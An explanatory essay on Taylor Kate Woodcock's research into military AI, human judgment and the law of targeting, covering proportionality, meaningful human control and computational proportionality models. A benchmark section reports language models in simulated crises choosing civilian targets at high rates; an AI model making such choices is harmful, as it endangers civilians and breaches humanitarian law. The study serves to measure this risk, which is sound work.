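# Taylor Kate Woodcock on military AI, human judgment and humanitarian law

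## Woodcock's research and the law of targeting

Taylor Kate Woodcock is an Australian international law researcher who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the legal judgments that armed forces make before an attack. After degrees at Deakin University in Melbourne and Leiden University, Woodcock became a doctoral researcher at the T.M.C. Asser Institute, a centre for international law in The Hague, in September 2020, according to the institute's profile, *Taylor Kate Woodcock LL.M.* The doctorate was part of DILEMA (Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence), a project that brought together lawyers, computer scientists and philosophers. The Dutch Research Council funded it for four years, according to the institute's *About the Project*. The institute's launch notice, *DILEMA research project on military AI formally started*, gives the project's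 main question as how to ensure that such technologies "support but never replace" soldiers' critical judgment. Woodcock defended the thesis at the University of Amsterdam on 25 March 2026 and is now a researcher at the institute. The university's *Mens-machine-interacties in machine learning* (2026) lists Marten Zwanenburg and Tom van Engers as the thesis supervisors and Berenice Boutin as co-supervisor.

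In the thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), Woodcock asks how machine learning shapes the legal assessments of people who use it to support their decisions, whereas lawyers who write about a new military technology usually ask whether it is lawful. (Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs derive statistical patterns from data rather than follow instructions written by a programmer.) The full text is under embargo until 25 March 2028, so for now any account of the thesis rests on its abstract, its table of contents and an interview Woodcock gave to the University of Amsterdam in April 2026.

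Woodcock's earliest listed publication on military technology, a short 2019 piece with Marta Bo, was about lethal autonomous weapons and war crimes. Woodcock widened the subject in two 2021 blog posts. In *Artificial intelligence: Is the answer more law?*, Woodcock replied to the legal scholar Andrew Murray's call for new international standards on AI, arguing that lawyers must first work out how far existing law assumes human agency. In *Eclipsing Human Rights*, Woodcock argued that human rights law governs military AI alongside the law of war, including through duties to investigate and to regulate the companies that develop it.

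The University of Amsterdam lists Woodcock's 2022 working paper with Tomasz Zurek, Magda Pacholska and Tom van Engers on modelling proportionality analysis computationally, and a 2024 chapter with Boutin on meaningful human control, the widely used but unsettled demand that people keep sufficient control over the use of force. Woodcock's article on AI and proportionality appeared online in November 2023 and in *Global Society* in 2024. In a chapter announced in the Asser Institute's *Rhetoric and regulation* (2025), Woodcock and Klaudia Klonowska criticise the habit of comparing AI's performance with that of people. The biography in Woodcock's thesis, *Human-machine (learning) interactions* (2026), also mentions forthcoming work in handbooks on AI law and on war crimes.

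### Distinction, precautions and proportionality

International humanitarian law (IHL) limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and whom they may attack. Its main provisions on targeting are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty on international armed conflicts. The limit on incidental civilian harm also applies in civil wars, as customary law. Suppose a commander is considering an air strike on a warehouse where the enemy stores rockets. Civilian labourers work there by day, and a block of flats stands across the street.

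Distinction is the duty to tell lawful targets from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim attacks only at lawful targets (Articles 48 and 51). Under Article 52 the warehouse is a lawful target if its use makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage. The flats are not a lawful target. The labourers remain civilians even though they work beside rockets, and they lose their protection from direct attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. If the commander's staff cannot tell whether a man in the yard is a fighter or a labourer, Article 50 requires them to treat him as a civilian.

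The rule on precautions (Article 57) requires constant care, and all feasible steps, to spare civilians. Those who plan or decide upon the strike must do everything feasible to verify that the building is a military objective. They must choose weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. A smaller bomb might leave the flats standing. At night the warehouse would be empty of labourers but the residents across the street would be at home, so choosing when to strike also requires judgment.

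Some danger to the residents may remain after these steps, and the rule of proportionality then applies. Articles 51 and 57 prohibit an attack whose expected incidental civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A strike aimed only at the rockets can therefore satisfy distinction and still be unlawful. The protocol does not set an acceptable ratio of civilian deaths to rockets destroyed. Five expected deaths might be excessive if the rockets are obsolete, but not if the enemy is about to fire them at a town. The assessment continues after takeoff. If a school bus stops outside the warehouse and the expected harm becomes excessive, Article 57 requires the attacker to cancel or suspend the strike.

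### Standards and the reasonable military commander

Legal theorists distinguish rules from standards. A speed limit is a rule, because once the speed is known there is little left to argue about. A duty to drive with due care is a standard, because its application depends on the road, the weather and the traffic. Rules are easier to follow and enforce, but they fit badly in circumstances their drafters did not foresee. Standards adapt to those circumstances, but they make the law less certain. Bohrer, in *Proportionality in military force at war's multiple levels*, reads the law of proportionality as a clear choice of flexibility over consistency.

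Woodcock also treats proportionality as an open standard and, in the interview published as the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), gives "feasible precautions" as another example. The distinction between rules and standards matters for AI because a programmer can encode a speed limit directly, but there is no agreed measure of "excessive" to encode. Even a rule that leaves no room for balancing, such as the ban on aiming at civilians, may take a good deal of judgment to apply, because someone must decide whether a particular person is a civilian.

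Commanders have to apply these norms before they know what an attack will do, so the protocol refers to harm that an attack "may be expected to cause" and to an advantage "anticipated". If the warehouse strike kills a family sheltering in the cellar, its lawfulness depends on whether the commander should have expected those deaths. A commander who expects excessive deaths and attacks anyway breaks the law even if the flats turn out to be empty. Van den Boogaard's *Proportionality in International Humanitarian Law* accordingly gives the actual outcome of an attack only a limited place in the legal analysis. Wilful ignorance is still no excuse, because the duty to verify obliges commanders to look for the facts on which they will rely.

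Such decisions are judged by the standard of the reasonable military commander, meaning what a competent commander could conclude from the information reasonably available at the time. A committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal used this standard in 2000. It is stricter than a test of good faith, because a sincere belief that civilian lives count for nothing does not make a commander's decision reasonable. But it rarely yields a single correct answer. Bohrer notes that reasonable commanders often differ over how much weight the competing considerations deserve. Two of them could therefore reach opposite decisions about the warehouse without either breaking the law.

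In *Human/Machine(-Learning) Interactions, Human Agency and the International Humanitarian Law Proportionality Standard*, Woodcock (2023) calls the standard of reasonableness intersubjective, meaning that its limits come from understandings that people share. Commanders learn what counts as a reasonable decision from training, experience and one another, and their decisions in turn shape what others come to regard as reasonable.

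If practice helps to set the standard, as this account holds, then careless practice can lower it without any change to the treaty's text. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) identifies this as a central risk of military AI, in which civilian protection "drifts downwards" as armed forces grow used to limited human judgment and replace qualitative assessment with probabilities.

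### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Public debate about military AI has focused on autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without human intervention. Woodcock works mainly on decision-support systems, software that informs or advises the people who decide on an attack but does not itself use force. In the warehouse case, an autonomous weapon would find and strike the building, while a decision-support system would show information on a screen and a person would still have to order the strike.

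Woodcock divides these systems by function. A recommendation system proposes a decision, for example that the strike on the warehouse is proportionate. An information system supplies facts for a decision, for example an estimate that thirty people are in the flats after ten in the evening. A single piece of software could do both. The information example is closer to existing practice. Armed forces already use computer programs to estimate the collateral damage of a planned attack, and Woodcock cites Palantir's Gotham, which analysts use to search very large data sets for patterns, as a sign of how machine learning is changing military intelligence. In the article, a system that judges proportionality itself is hypothetical. Woodcock assumes for the sake of argument that engineers could build one, without conceding that they can.

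Woodcock chose to study decision-support systems for two practical reasons. Armed forces face far fewer obstacles to deploying them in the short term than to fielding autonomous weapons, and states are less likely to adopt new international rules for them. In an interview with the Asser Institute, Woodcock added that the long-running talks among government experts in Geneva dealt only with autonomous weapons, and so had drawn attention away from problems that may be more urgent. Meanwhile, militaries could adopt decision-support software "with far less scrutiny than is warranted".

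The forecast about regulation has held up reasonably well. In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Article 36, a campaign group named after the protocol's provision on the legal review of new weapons, urged states to begin negotiating a legal instrument on autonomous weapons at a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Human Rights Watch addressed its 2026 recommendations on military AI in general to informal exchanges at the United Nations, a much earlier stage of diplomacy. Article 36 also describes a pattern of more attacks "with scant human evaluation" when AI is used in targeting. If that is accurate, having a person at the end of the process is weak evidence that anyone has exercised the judgment the law requires.

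Woodcock argues in the interview, much as in the 2021 post, that lawyers should establish how existing law applies before concluding that states need a new treaty. Interpretive guidance might then be enough, on the model of the Tallinn Manual, in which experts set out how international law applies to cyber operations.

### Law as a practice

Woodcock's choice of subject reflects a view of law as a practice, something that people do together by interpreting norms, applying them to facts and arguing about the result. Many lawyers instead treat IHL as a body of rules against which they can check a weapon or an attack. Woodcock's view comes from practice theory, a school of social thought that studies what its exponents call "socially meaningful patterns of action". On this view, legal reasoning happens in the planning of the warehouse strike as well as in court. An intelligence officer reports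 that the building holds rockets, a legal adviser asks how old the report is and who lives across the street, a weapons specialist proposes a smaller bomb, and the commander decides whether the remaining harm would be excessive. Each makes or tests a claim that the others may accept or reject, and together they help determine what words such as "feasible" and "excessive" mean in practice.

Woodcock uses "human agency" to mean people's involvement in such a practice. Woodcock began with a more familiar idea in the 2021 post, which adopted Murray's account of agency. That account draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz and requires a capacity to choose, available choices and freedom from interference. On this view, software that filters what a commander sees reduces agency almost by definition, because it interferes with a free choice. But staff officers have always filtered what commanders see.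 By the 2023 article, Woodcock had moved from why individuals act to how they take part in a shared activity, and the table of contents of Woodcock's thesis lists a section on "interactional agency". The newer concept can be used to compare filtering by staff, which a commander can question in conversation, with filtering by a machine-learning model.

Woodcock's approach also fits the way armed forces work. They spread targeting decisions across a chain of command, and Article 57 places its duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", in the plural. A criminal court would normally have to ask what a particular defendant did and intended. Suppose that software has labelled everyone in the warehouse yard a fighter, and that the commander sees the labels, believes them and orders the strike. The commander intended the attack and caused it, so someone looking for individual intention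 and causation would find both, but can miss the fact that nobody on the staff considered whether the people in the yard were civilians. Woodcock's approach is designed to detect that kind of change. The obligations of IHL remain with people, and Woodcock insists that commanders stay responsible for meeting them.

The concept's weakness is that it also covers an officer who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day. Defining agency as involvement in a practice does not by itself show what is wrong with that. Woodcock accepts that involvement comes in degrees and holds that the kind needed depends on the particular norm. Checking a speed against a limit requires very little involvement. Deciding whether the deaths of five people across the street would be excessive requires someone to weigh those deaths against the military gain in that attack's circumstances, and to be able to give reasons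 for the result.

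## Human control and the comparison between people and machines

Much of the debate over military AI concerns two ideas. One is that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, and the other is that it should matter legally whether machines perform better than people. Woodcock has written critiques of both, the first with Berenice Boutin and the second with Klaudia Klonowska, whose doctoral thesis in the DILEMA project was about decision-support systems.

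### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. It attracts wide support partly because it does not specify how much control is enough or what must be controlled. Boutin and Woodcock (2024), in *Aspects of Realizing (Meaningful) Human Control*, a chapter that first circulated in May 2022, call the notion relatively indeterminate and hard to put into practice. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* traces the competing definitions to the values of the people who propose them, some of whom see control mainly as a moral demand for human dignity in war. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (2022) draws on official statements, policy papers and academic work from 2013 to 2021 to identify five core elements, including awareness and "weaponeering", the matching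 of a weapon to its target.

The legal basis for requiring human control is also uncertain. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point points out that the law of armed conflict requires weapons and methods of warfare to comply with existing obligations, but does not explicitly require human control. Anyone who demands human control therefore has to explain which of those obligations it serves.

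Boutin and Woodcock consider the purpose of human control and relate it to human agency and responsibility, which do not always occur together. The commander who trusted the software's labels in the warehouse yard remained responsible but exercised little judgment. A staff might also debate every fact carefully and still leave it unclear who is responsible for the result. Checking only whether somebody could have pressed "cancel" would miss both problems.

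The same test is useless for decision-support systems because a person orders every strike, so the test is always met. Boutin and Woodcock therefore want a notion of control that covers military AI in general. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini extend the notion similarly in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, arguing that time pressure, limited human attention and opaque software can leave people with little influence over decisions for which they formally keep authority. Extending the notion risks making an already vague demand vaguer.

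States have agreed on little, even about autonomous weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the UN talks ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, and that 128 countries will keep talking until 2028 after Russia blocked formal negotiations. Opposition from the United States and Russia also weakened the final agreement, which leaves open whether any future measures would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

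Woodcock has since relied less on the phrase "meaningful human control". The thesis *Human-machine (learning) interactions* discusses the concept's "emergence, contestation, and limits" in the section just before the one on interactional agency.

### Compliance by design and legal review

Boutin and Woodcock try to make control workable by putting more weight on the stages before deployment, an approach they call "compliance by design". The Asser Institute (2022) presents it as a response to warfare in which technology stands between decision-makers and the facts. By the time a commander looks at a screen, other people have chosen the data behind it and the categories it displays.

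Suppose the developers of the warehouse software allowed only two labels for people in the yard, "fighter" and "civilian", and made the program choose the likelier one. A man rated 55 per cent likely to be a fighter would appear simply as a fighter. The staff would still owe him the benefit of the doubt, but the screen wouldn't show them that there was any doubt. It is easier to request a third label or a visible score during development than in the middle of an operation.

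Compliance by design could also mean, more ambitiously, that engineers build the legal tests into the machine. Tomasz Zurek, Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers sketched a hypothetical targeting system of that kind in a paper that the institute announced alongside Boutin and Woodcock's. In the more modest version, designers leave people able to apply the tests themselves. Woodcock's later work on proportionality fits this version better, because nobody can finish an assessment in advance if it depends on the circumstances of the attack.

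Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, is more optimistic about what people can settle beforehand. Wood argues that an autonomous system can extend its user's will, and that people who use it this way keep both control and responsibility. This is persuasive when, for example, a commander confines a weapon to an empty stretch of sea for one hour, because that is a real decision about the danger to civilians. It is less persuasive for the warehouse, where a school bus may arrive after the commander has set the limits.

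Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires states to determine, before deployment, whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. This duty is hard to apply to decision-support software, which does not itself use force. Woodcock and Klonowska discussed what the duty means for such software, and the technical difficulties of reviewing a system during its design and development, in *Legal Review of AWS*, a 2023 episode of the podcast Law and the Future of War. One difficulty is that if reviewers wait for the finished product, important choices may be too expensive to reverse, but if they start early, the system they examine will still change. Retraining may change it again after approval.

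According to the Asser Institute (2026), Woodcock and Marta Bo took part in informal UN exchanges on military AI in 2026 and afterwards urged states to share their experience as they develop legal reviews for decision-support systems. They also want states to consider international law during procurement and to clarify what extra precautions using these systems requires.

### Whether AI performs better than people

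Supporters of military AI often argue that its speed, accuracy and certainty will help armed forces obey IHL. In their 2025 chapter, Klonowska and Woodcock examine both the merits of this argument and its use as rhetoric, since, according to the Asser Institute's summary, it also helps states justify large investments. They object to framing the question as a choice between people and machines, because adopting a targeting system also changes the rest of the process.

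Van Turennout's *AI in the battlefield* includes a more detailed summary of the chapter, but Microsoft's Copilot wrote it, so it is a weaker guide to what the two researchers argue. Its example is the drone, which took the pilot out of the aircraft but also changed how armed forces conduct surveillance and created new jobs for people. Woodcock's thesis has a section on the "replacement fallacy", which appears to concern the same mistake. The Copilot summary adds that neither side of the comparison is uniform, because soldiers differ from one another and get tired, and software changes with each update.

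Speed figures don't show how staff use the time they save. If software finds the warehouse in ten minutes instead of two hours, staff could use the saved time to check who lives across the street, or they could attack more targets. The Copilot summary notes that faster operations can leave less time for verification and precautions. It also attributes higher civilian casualties in Gaza to faster AI-driven targeting. That claim needs separate evidence, because commanders' decisions about how many civilian deaths to accept could also have raised the toll.

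Accuracy figures leave out important information even if test results hold up in war. Suppose that 2,000 people live in a district and 100 of them are fighters. A system that classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly will flag 95 of the fighters, but it will also flag 95 of the 1,900 civilians, so half of the people it marks as fighters are civilians. The 95 per cent figure is correct, but it would mislead almost any commander who saw it without the other numbers.

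Klonowska and Woodcock conclude that lawyers should study in detail how people and systems interact. Van Turennout quotes them as saying that even a system that performs well "can nevertheless lead to unintended consequences in targeting". Research outside the military gives this some support. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* reports that the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence found that combinations of people and AI do not, on average, outperform the better of the two working alone. But someone who trusts the machine could use the same finding to argue for removing the person.

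Woodcock had made a more strictly legal objection in the article on proportionality. Woodcock argues that asking whether AI can "comply better" equates an algorithm's output with human judgment and obscures commanders' continuing responsibility for applying the law. It also treats IHL as concerned only with effects, whereas IHL aims to limit harm partly by imposing standards that demand a certain quality of decision-making. Woodcock does not oppose rigorous testing, and acknowledges that IHL has failed to prevent much civilian harm.

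### The case for the comparison

The legal scholar Eric Talbot Jensen raises a doctrinal objection in a 2020 article that Woodcock discusses. Jensen found no consensus among states that the law requires a human decision in selecting and engaging targets. Jensen also saw no legal basis for prohibiting or limiting weapons that use machine learning, because legal reviews can deal with worries about predictability and accountability. In the article on proportionality, Woodcock examines which particular norms call for discretionary judgment and does not try to prove that a general requirement exists. A lack of consensus on a general requirement does not settle whether particular norms call for such judgment.

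Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at the University of Copenhagen, makes the moral case for autonomous weapons. *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (May 2025) defends an earlier prediction that combat with machines will eventually be more humane than combat with human soldiers. Heller would permit an autonomous weapon only in situations where it can comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers do, and would require the state that wants the weapon to show this. He thinks machines may soon meet this standard in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

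The prediction rests heavily on human weaknesses. Fear, anger, noise and fatigue distort soldiers' judgment, and training cannot realistically reproduce the fear of death. Machines can train on far more situations and feel no fear. Engineers have also reduced bias in AI in several civilian fields, whereas Heller considers human bias almost impossible to remove in combat. Bo objected that there are few statistics on human targeting errors to compare with a machine's. Heller answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that there are extensive records of how accurately soldiers shoot.

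Heller also disputes the claim that IHL always needs human judgment. Most of its categories are binary and depend on visible behaviour, so a soldier who wants to surrender has not done so until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic" and thinks soldiers can follow the law only because it is so simple. There are exceptions, such as Heller's example of two boys playing with toy guns. But almost all of these examples concern distinction, and Woodcock's argument is strongest for proportionality, which does not depend on recognising anything visible.

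Woodcock had written that algorithms in decision-support systems can "hamper" users' autonomy by shaping their choices, and Bo quoted the phrase against Heller. Heller replies that "enable" would be a better word if the software helps soldiers identify lawful targets more accurately and fewer civilians die. Heller accepts that people often trust machines too much but adds that they also ignore good advice from machines, and evidence is needed to establish which happens more often.

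### If machines do cause less harm

Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Suppose software cuts average civilian deaths per strike from two to one, and its speed lets an air force go from 100 strikes a month to 300. Monthly deaths rise from 200 to 300. The software does better in a comparison of individual decisions, and only a study of the whole targeting process would reveal the increase. On this point Klonowska and Woodcock improve the comparison more than they refute it. Heller could accept their argument, since a consequentialist has every reason to count all the deaths, along with any that the extra strikes might prevent by shortening the war.

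Woodcock's legal claim holds even in the harder case where total deaths also fall. The law requires someone to assess each attack in advance, and a low death toll does not show that anyone did. Her claim does not imply that armed forces should refuse the software. A commander who ignored a tool with a proven record of sparing civilians might well breach the duty of precaution. The sensible position for someone who agrees with Woodcock is to use the tool and still assess each attack.

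That compromise fails only if the commander's assessment makes the results worse, for instance because commanders keep overruling good advice. Woodcock would then have to hold either that legal reasoning is worth some additional deaths or that it saves lives in ways a trial would not measure. For example, commanders who have stopped weighing civilian harm may be unable to tell when the software has gone wrong. The second position is much easier to defend, but it is a claim about effects, so it needs the kind of evidence Heller asks for.

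Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, reach a conclusion close to Woodcock's without disputing Heller's forecast. They argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules better than soldiers do. IHL permits attacks on legitimate targets but does not oblige anyone to carry them out. A sniper may lawfully shoot an enemy soldier bathing in a river, but may also decide not to. A machine built to strike every lawful target would use force to the full extent the law allows. Shany and Shereshevsky regard the freedom to hold back as fundamental to human dignity. They find more support for a requirement of human control in human rights law than in IHL.

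Woodcock is concerned with judgment that the law requires. Shany and Shereshevsky defend a choice that the law leaves open, so their argument applies even where a rule is simple enough for a machine to follow, which is where Woodcock's is weakest. Heller is not persuaded by this appeal to compassion, arguing that sparing people who may lawfully be killed can have unintended consequences that make war less humane, and that compassion brings biases with it. A commander could also program a weapon to spare certain lawful targets, although that would be a general policy and not a decision about the man in the river. A person using decision-support software can still decline to attack, so Shany and Shereshevsky's argument has less force there, unless people defer to the machine so readily that they no longer consider declining.

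### A benchmark of language models

Answering Heller's question requires data, and a little now exists on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Armed forces have begun to use these models in planning. Thunderforge, a project of the US Defense Innovation Unit with Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril, is meant to draft operations plans and play out courses of action in simulated war games. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how three general-purpose models choose targets: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1.

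Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises across three regions. The models acted for the nations involved and chose from a fixed list of actions over many turns. Drinkall counted how often they chose civilian or dual-use targets, and scored their tolerance for civilian harm with a simulated casualty value adapted from military doctrine.

All three models targeted civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and had a mean casualty value of 28.4, compared with 0.90 and 17.6 for Gemini 2.5. Across the simulations, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

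These results are good evidence that general-purpose models can choose unlawful targets and that the choice of model matters. They do not show whether AI does better than people, because no human officers played the same crises. They also do not show what would happen if a commander and a legal adviser reviewed each proposal, which is the interaction that Klonowska and Woodcock want researchers to study. A high casualty value cannot show that the harm was excessive without a measure of the military advantage expected from each strike. Drinkall does not claim to measure the models against objectively correct answers or to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave, and developers have since released newer models.

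### Technology companies

Drinkall describes the choice of a model as a choice about acceptable legal and moral risk. Companies make many such choices before a commander sees the product. At the European Society of International Law's conference in Berlin in September 2025, Woodcock argued that companies that develop military AI contribute to how people understand and interpret international law. According to the Asser Institute (2025), Woodcock pointed to apparently technical decisions about how to prepare data and what counts as accurate performance. For example, how a developer labels people in the data can influence whom a user later regards as a member of a militant group. Such influences are hard to resist once a system is in use.

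Woodcock also argued that companies shape the debate through marketing. When they advertise AI that makes armed forces better and faster, their audience readily imagines that it will also make those forces more lawful. The argument about design is easier to accept, because labels directly affect what appears on the screen. Showing that marketing changes how law is interpreted would require more evidence, such as a military manual that adopts a company's claims.

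The subject is still a small part of Woodcock's public work. A talk in Delft two months later, listed on the University of Amsterdam's *T.K. (Taylor) Woodcock LLM* page, was about distinction, precautions and proportionality. After the 2026 UN exchanges, however, Bo and Woodcock included corporate responsibility and liability among the questions states should address, citing industry's growing involvement in targeting decisions.

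## Software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate

In January 2022 Tomasz Zurek, Woodcock, Magda Pacholska and Tom van Engers published a working paper, *Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under International Humanitarian Law*. It presents a mathematical model of the proportionality rule, designed for military decision-support systems. Less than two years later, in the article on proportionality, Woodcock argued that software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate is not fit for purpose.

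### The weighting model

The four researchers presented their findings at a workshop on AI and law in December 2021, according to the Asser Institute's *New Working Paper on Computational Modelling of the Proportionality Analysis under IHL* (2022). The paper's abstract only outlines the model, so the description here relies on Vestner's *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation* (2024), which quotes from the paper.

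The model compares two values, incidental harm and military advantage. Incidental harm covers civilian deaths, physical and mental injuries, and damage to civilian objects. Military advantage depends on factors such as ground gained, disruption of the enemy's activities, the safety of the attacker's own troops and the enemy's morale. It also includes the protection of civilians, so destroying rockets aimed at a town could count as an advantage for that reason too. Each value has a numerical weight that represents its relative importance, and the model accounts for probabilities. It classes the harm as excessive if it outweighs the advantage.

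The choice of weights can change the software's recommendation. Suppose it scores the expected harm from the warehouse strike at 6 and the advantage at 7. With equal weights, the strike passes. If harm has a weight of 1.5, it counts as 9 against 7 and the strike fails, although nothing about the rockets or the flats has changed. The legal question is therefore how to weight harm against advantage, and the treaty does not provide any weights.

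Lawyers disagree about how to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Lieber Institute's *An Operational Perspective of Military Advantage and Proportionality* quotes Michael Schmitt, a leading scholar of the law of war, who writes that the rule "is not a balancing test nor a scale resting at equilibrium". Woodcock cites a commentary in which "excessive" means a "significant imbalance". By that definition, equal weights are too strict, because harm that slightly exceeds the advantage is not yet excessive. Van den Boogaard (2019), in *Determining Excessiveness and a Plea for Tilting the Balance Towards Humanity*, would instead give more weight to civilian harm. A programmer who enters equal weights has taken a position in this dispute, perhaps without knowing it exists.

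The working paper includes its own preliminary doubts, especially about explainability and the standard of the reasonable commander. The example illustrates both. "Nine against seven" explains a decision only if someone can defend the two scores and the weight. If reasonable commanders may reach opposite conclusions about the warehouse, a model with one set of weights will recommend against a decision that the law allows one of them to make.

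### Later versions of the model

Zurek and van Engers developed the idea further with the lawyer Jonathan Kwik. *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* divides expected harm by expected advantage and classes an attack as legal if the result does not exceed a threshold, *p*. This threshold replaces the weight on harm, and somebody still has to choose its value. In the invented example, a harm of 6 divided by an advantage of 7 is about 0.86, so the strike passes if *p* is 1 and fails if *p* is 0.67. Setting *p* at 0.67 is the same as giving harm a weight of 1.5.

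*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) sets out a fuller procedure. The system lists possible attacks and predicts the results of each, ignoring any result that has no reasonable chance of occurring. It then scores each remaining result, multiplies the score by the result's probability and adds up the products. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the exploding rockets will bring down the flats and kill fifty people, and a 90 per cent chance that no civilian will die. If the score simply counts deaths, this strike gets the same score as one certain to kill five. If engineers have set the cut-off for a "reasonable chance" at 15 per cent, the system ignores the fifty possible deaths and predicts none.

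Zurek and colleagues acknowledge that the hardest part is expressing harm and advantage in numbers, which a computer model needs but commanders do not have to provide. Any commander would prefer five civilian deaths to ten, but it is much less clear whether a farmer's death is less grave than a health worker's, or whether destroying a museum full of art is worse than destroying a hotel with civilians inside. They suggest that people could write a scoring formula, or that a machine-learning program could learn to imitate human annotators' scores for many possible outcomes. They call this scoring the most controversial element of their approach, and leave open the option of having a commander do it.

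They want the legal tests themselves to remain explicit formulas. One benefit is that anyone can find a mistake in a formula by hand, which would not be true of a test inside a neural network. Their own paper has an example. In the 2023 version, an attack passes if its military advantage is no greater than *p* times a civilian well-being score that falls as harm rises. Taken literally, this reverses the law. If *p* is 1 and civilian well-being is 5, an attack with an advantage of 4 passes, but an attack that does the same harm for an advantage of 6 fails. The earlier ratio does not have this fault, so the reversal is probably a slip.

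Other models rest on assumptions that are harder to justify legally. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) describes a simulation in which a human operator and an AI agent assess proportionality together. The simulation starts from a lawful balance, but under high uncertainty the military advantage turns sharply negative while the expected harm stays high. This happens partly because the model makes military advantage depend on authority, whereas under the treaty it depends on what the attack is expected to achieve. Zurek and van Engers have meanwhile returned to the general problem. *Tipping the Scales* (Araszkiewicz, Zurek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to balance legal principles that apply to varying degrees, for use in law and other kinds of decision-making.

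### Woodcock's case against recommendation systems

Woodcock argues that even if engineers could build a recommendation system, its output would differ in kind from the judgment the law requires, so commanders who relied on it would change the nature of the proportionality assessment.

The working paper and the article are partly compatible, because a model can help researchers see how a verdict depends on its weights even if no commander should act on that verdict. But the working paper presents its model as one for military decision-support systems, and in the article Woodcock rejects proportionality recommendations from such systems. The article is also about machine learning, whereas people can write a weighting formula by hand. An objection to learning from past data does not apply to a handwritten formula, although it does apply to scores that a program has learned from annotators.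 The objection that harm and advantage have no common measure applies to both techniques.

### Judging the particular case

Woodcock first argues that whether harm would be excessive depends on context, whereas a machine-learning model assesses a new case by how well it fits patterns in earlier ones. The model does not assess facts on their own terms, such as whether people in a warehouse yard are taking part in hostilities. It also finds correlations without distinguishing the relevant ones. If most of the approved strikes in its training data took place at night, it might treat darkness as a sign of proportionality, even though residents across the street are at home then. Woodcock doubts that more data would solve the problem, because a commander also draws on background knowledge of the conflict, the aims of the operation and the armed forces' limitations.

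Commanders learn from past cases too, but a good commander can explain why an earlier strike is relevant and notice when it is not. The machine learning that Woodcock had in mind could do neither. Woodcock's technical sources, which include Gary Marcus's 2018 critique of deep learning and a 2020 paper by Momin Malik on the limits of machine learning, mostly describe systems that turn a fixed kind of input into a prediction.

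A language model in 2026 can read the intelligence report, the legal adviser's note and the aims of the operation, and then write an assessment that mentions the residents. Although it learned from past data, it can respond to a fact that no programmer anticipated. The general claim that software cannot take account of a case's particular circumstances is therefore out of date, but a narrower objection still holds. The reasons a model writes down may be good without being what produced its recommendation, so a commander cannot rely on them to reveal an error in how it reached its answer.

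Fluent legal prose doesn't guarantee sound legal reasoning. In *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs*, Thais, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) tested models on realistic scenarios annotated by human rights lawyers and other professionals. The test follows the steps of legal analysis, from identifying the issue and finding the rule to applying it and proposing a remedy. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.339 to 0.577 across models, and from 0.025 to 0.774 across individual tasks. These were questions of human rights law, so the scores are weak evidence of how the same models would handle a proportionality assessment. *WARBENCH* (2026) is more relevant because it uses military scenarios, intended partly to expose models' blind spots about international law. Low scores on such tests are a good reason for caution now, but they don't show that software is unfit in principle, because developers can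 improve them.

### Comparing things with no common measure

Woodcock also argues that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, whereas machine learning works by statistics. In Woodcock's view, a program also cannot compute the shared understandings that limit what is reasonable. These objections would apply even to a model that read every document perfectly. In a draft resolution on autonomous weapons, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (2022) similarly treated proportionality as a matter of values and interpretation "rather than numbers or technical indicators".

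The legal theorist Giovanni Sartor, in *The Logic of Proportionality*, analyses such assessments as quantitative reasoning even when nobody uses numbers. This is a serious difficulty for Woodcock, because anyone who finds harm excessive has compared two amounts. If the lack of a common unit made that impossible, commanders could not do it either. The lack of a unit is a good argument against a fixed ratio between lives and rockets, and so against the weighting model. It is a weaker argument against a language model, which can compare the two in words as a legal adviser would. Although a language model runs on arithmetic, it need not assign a number to each life.

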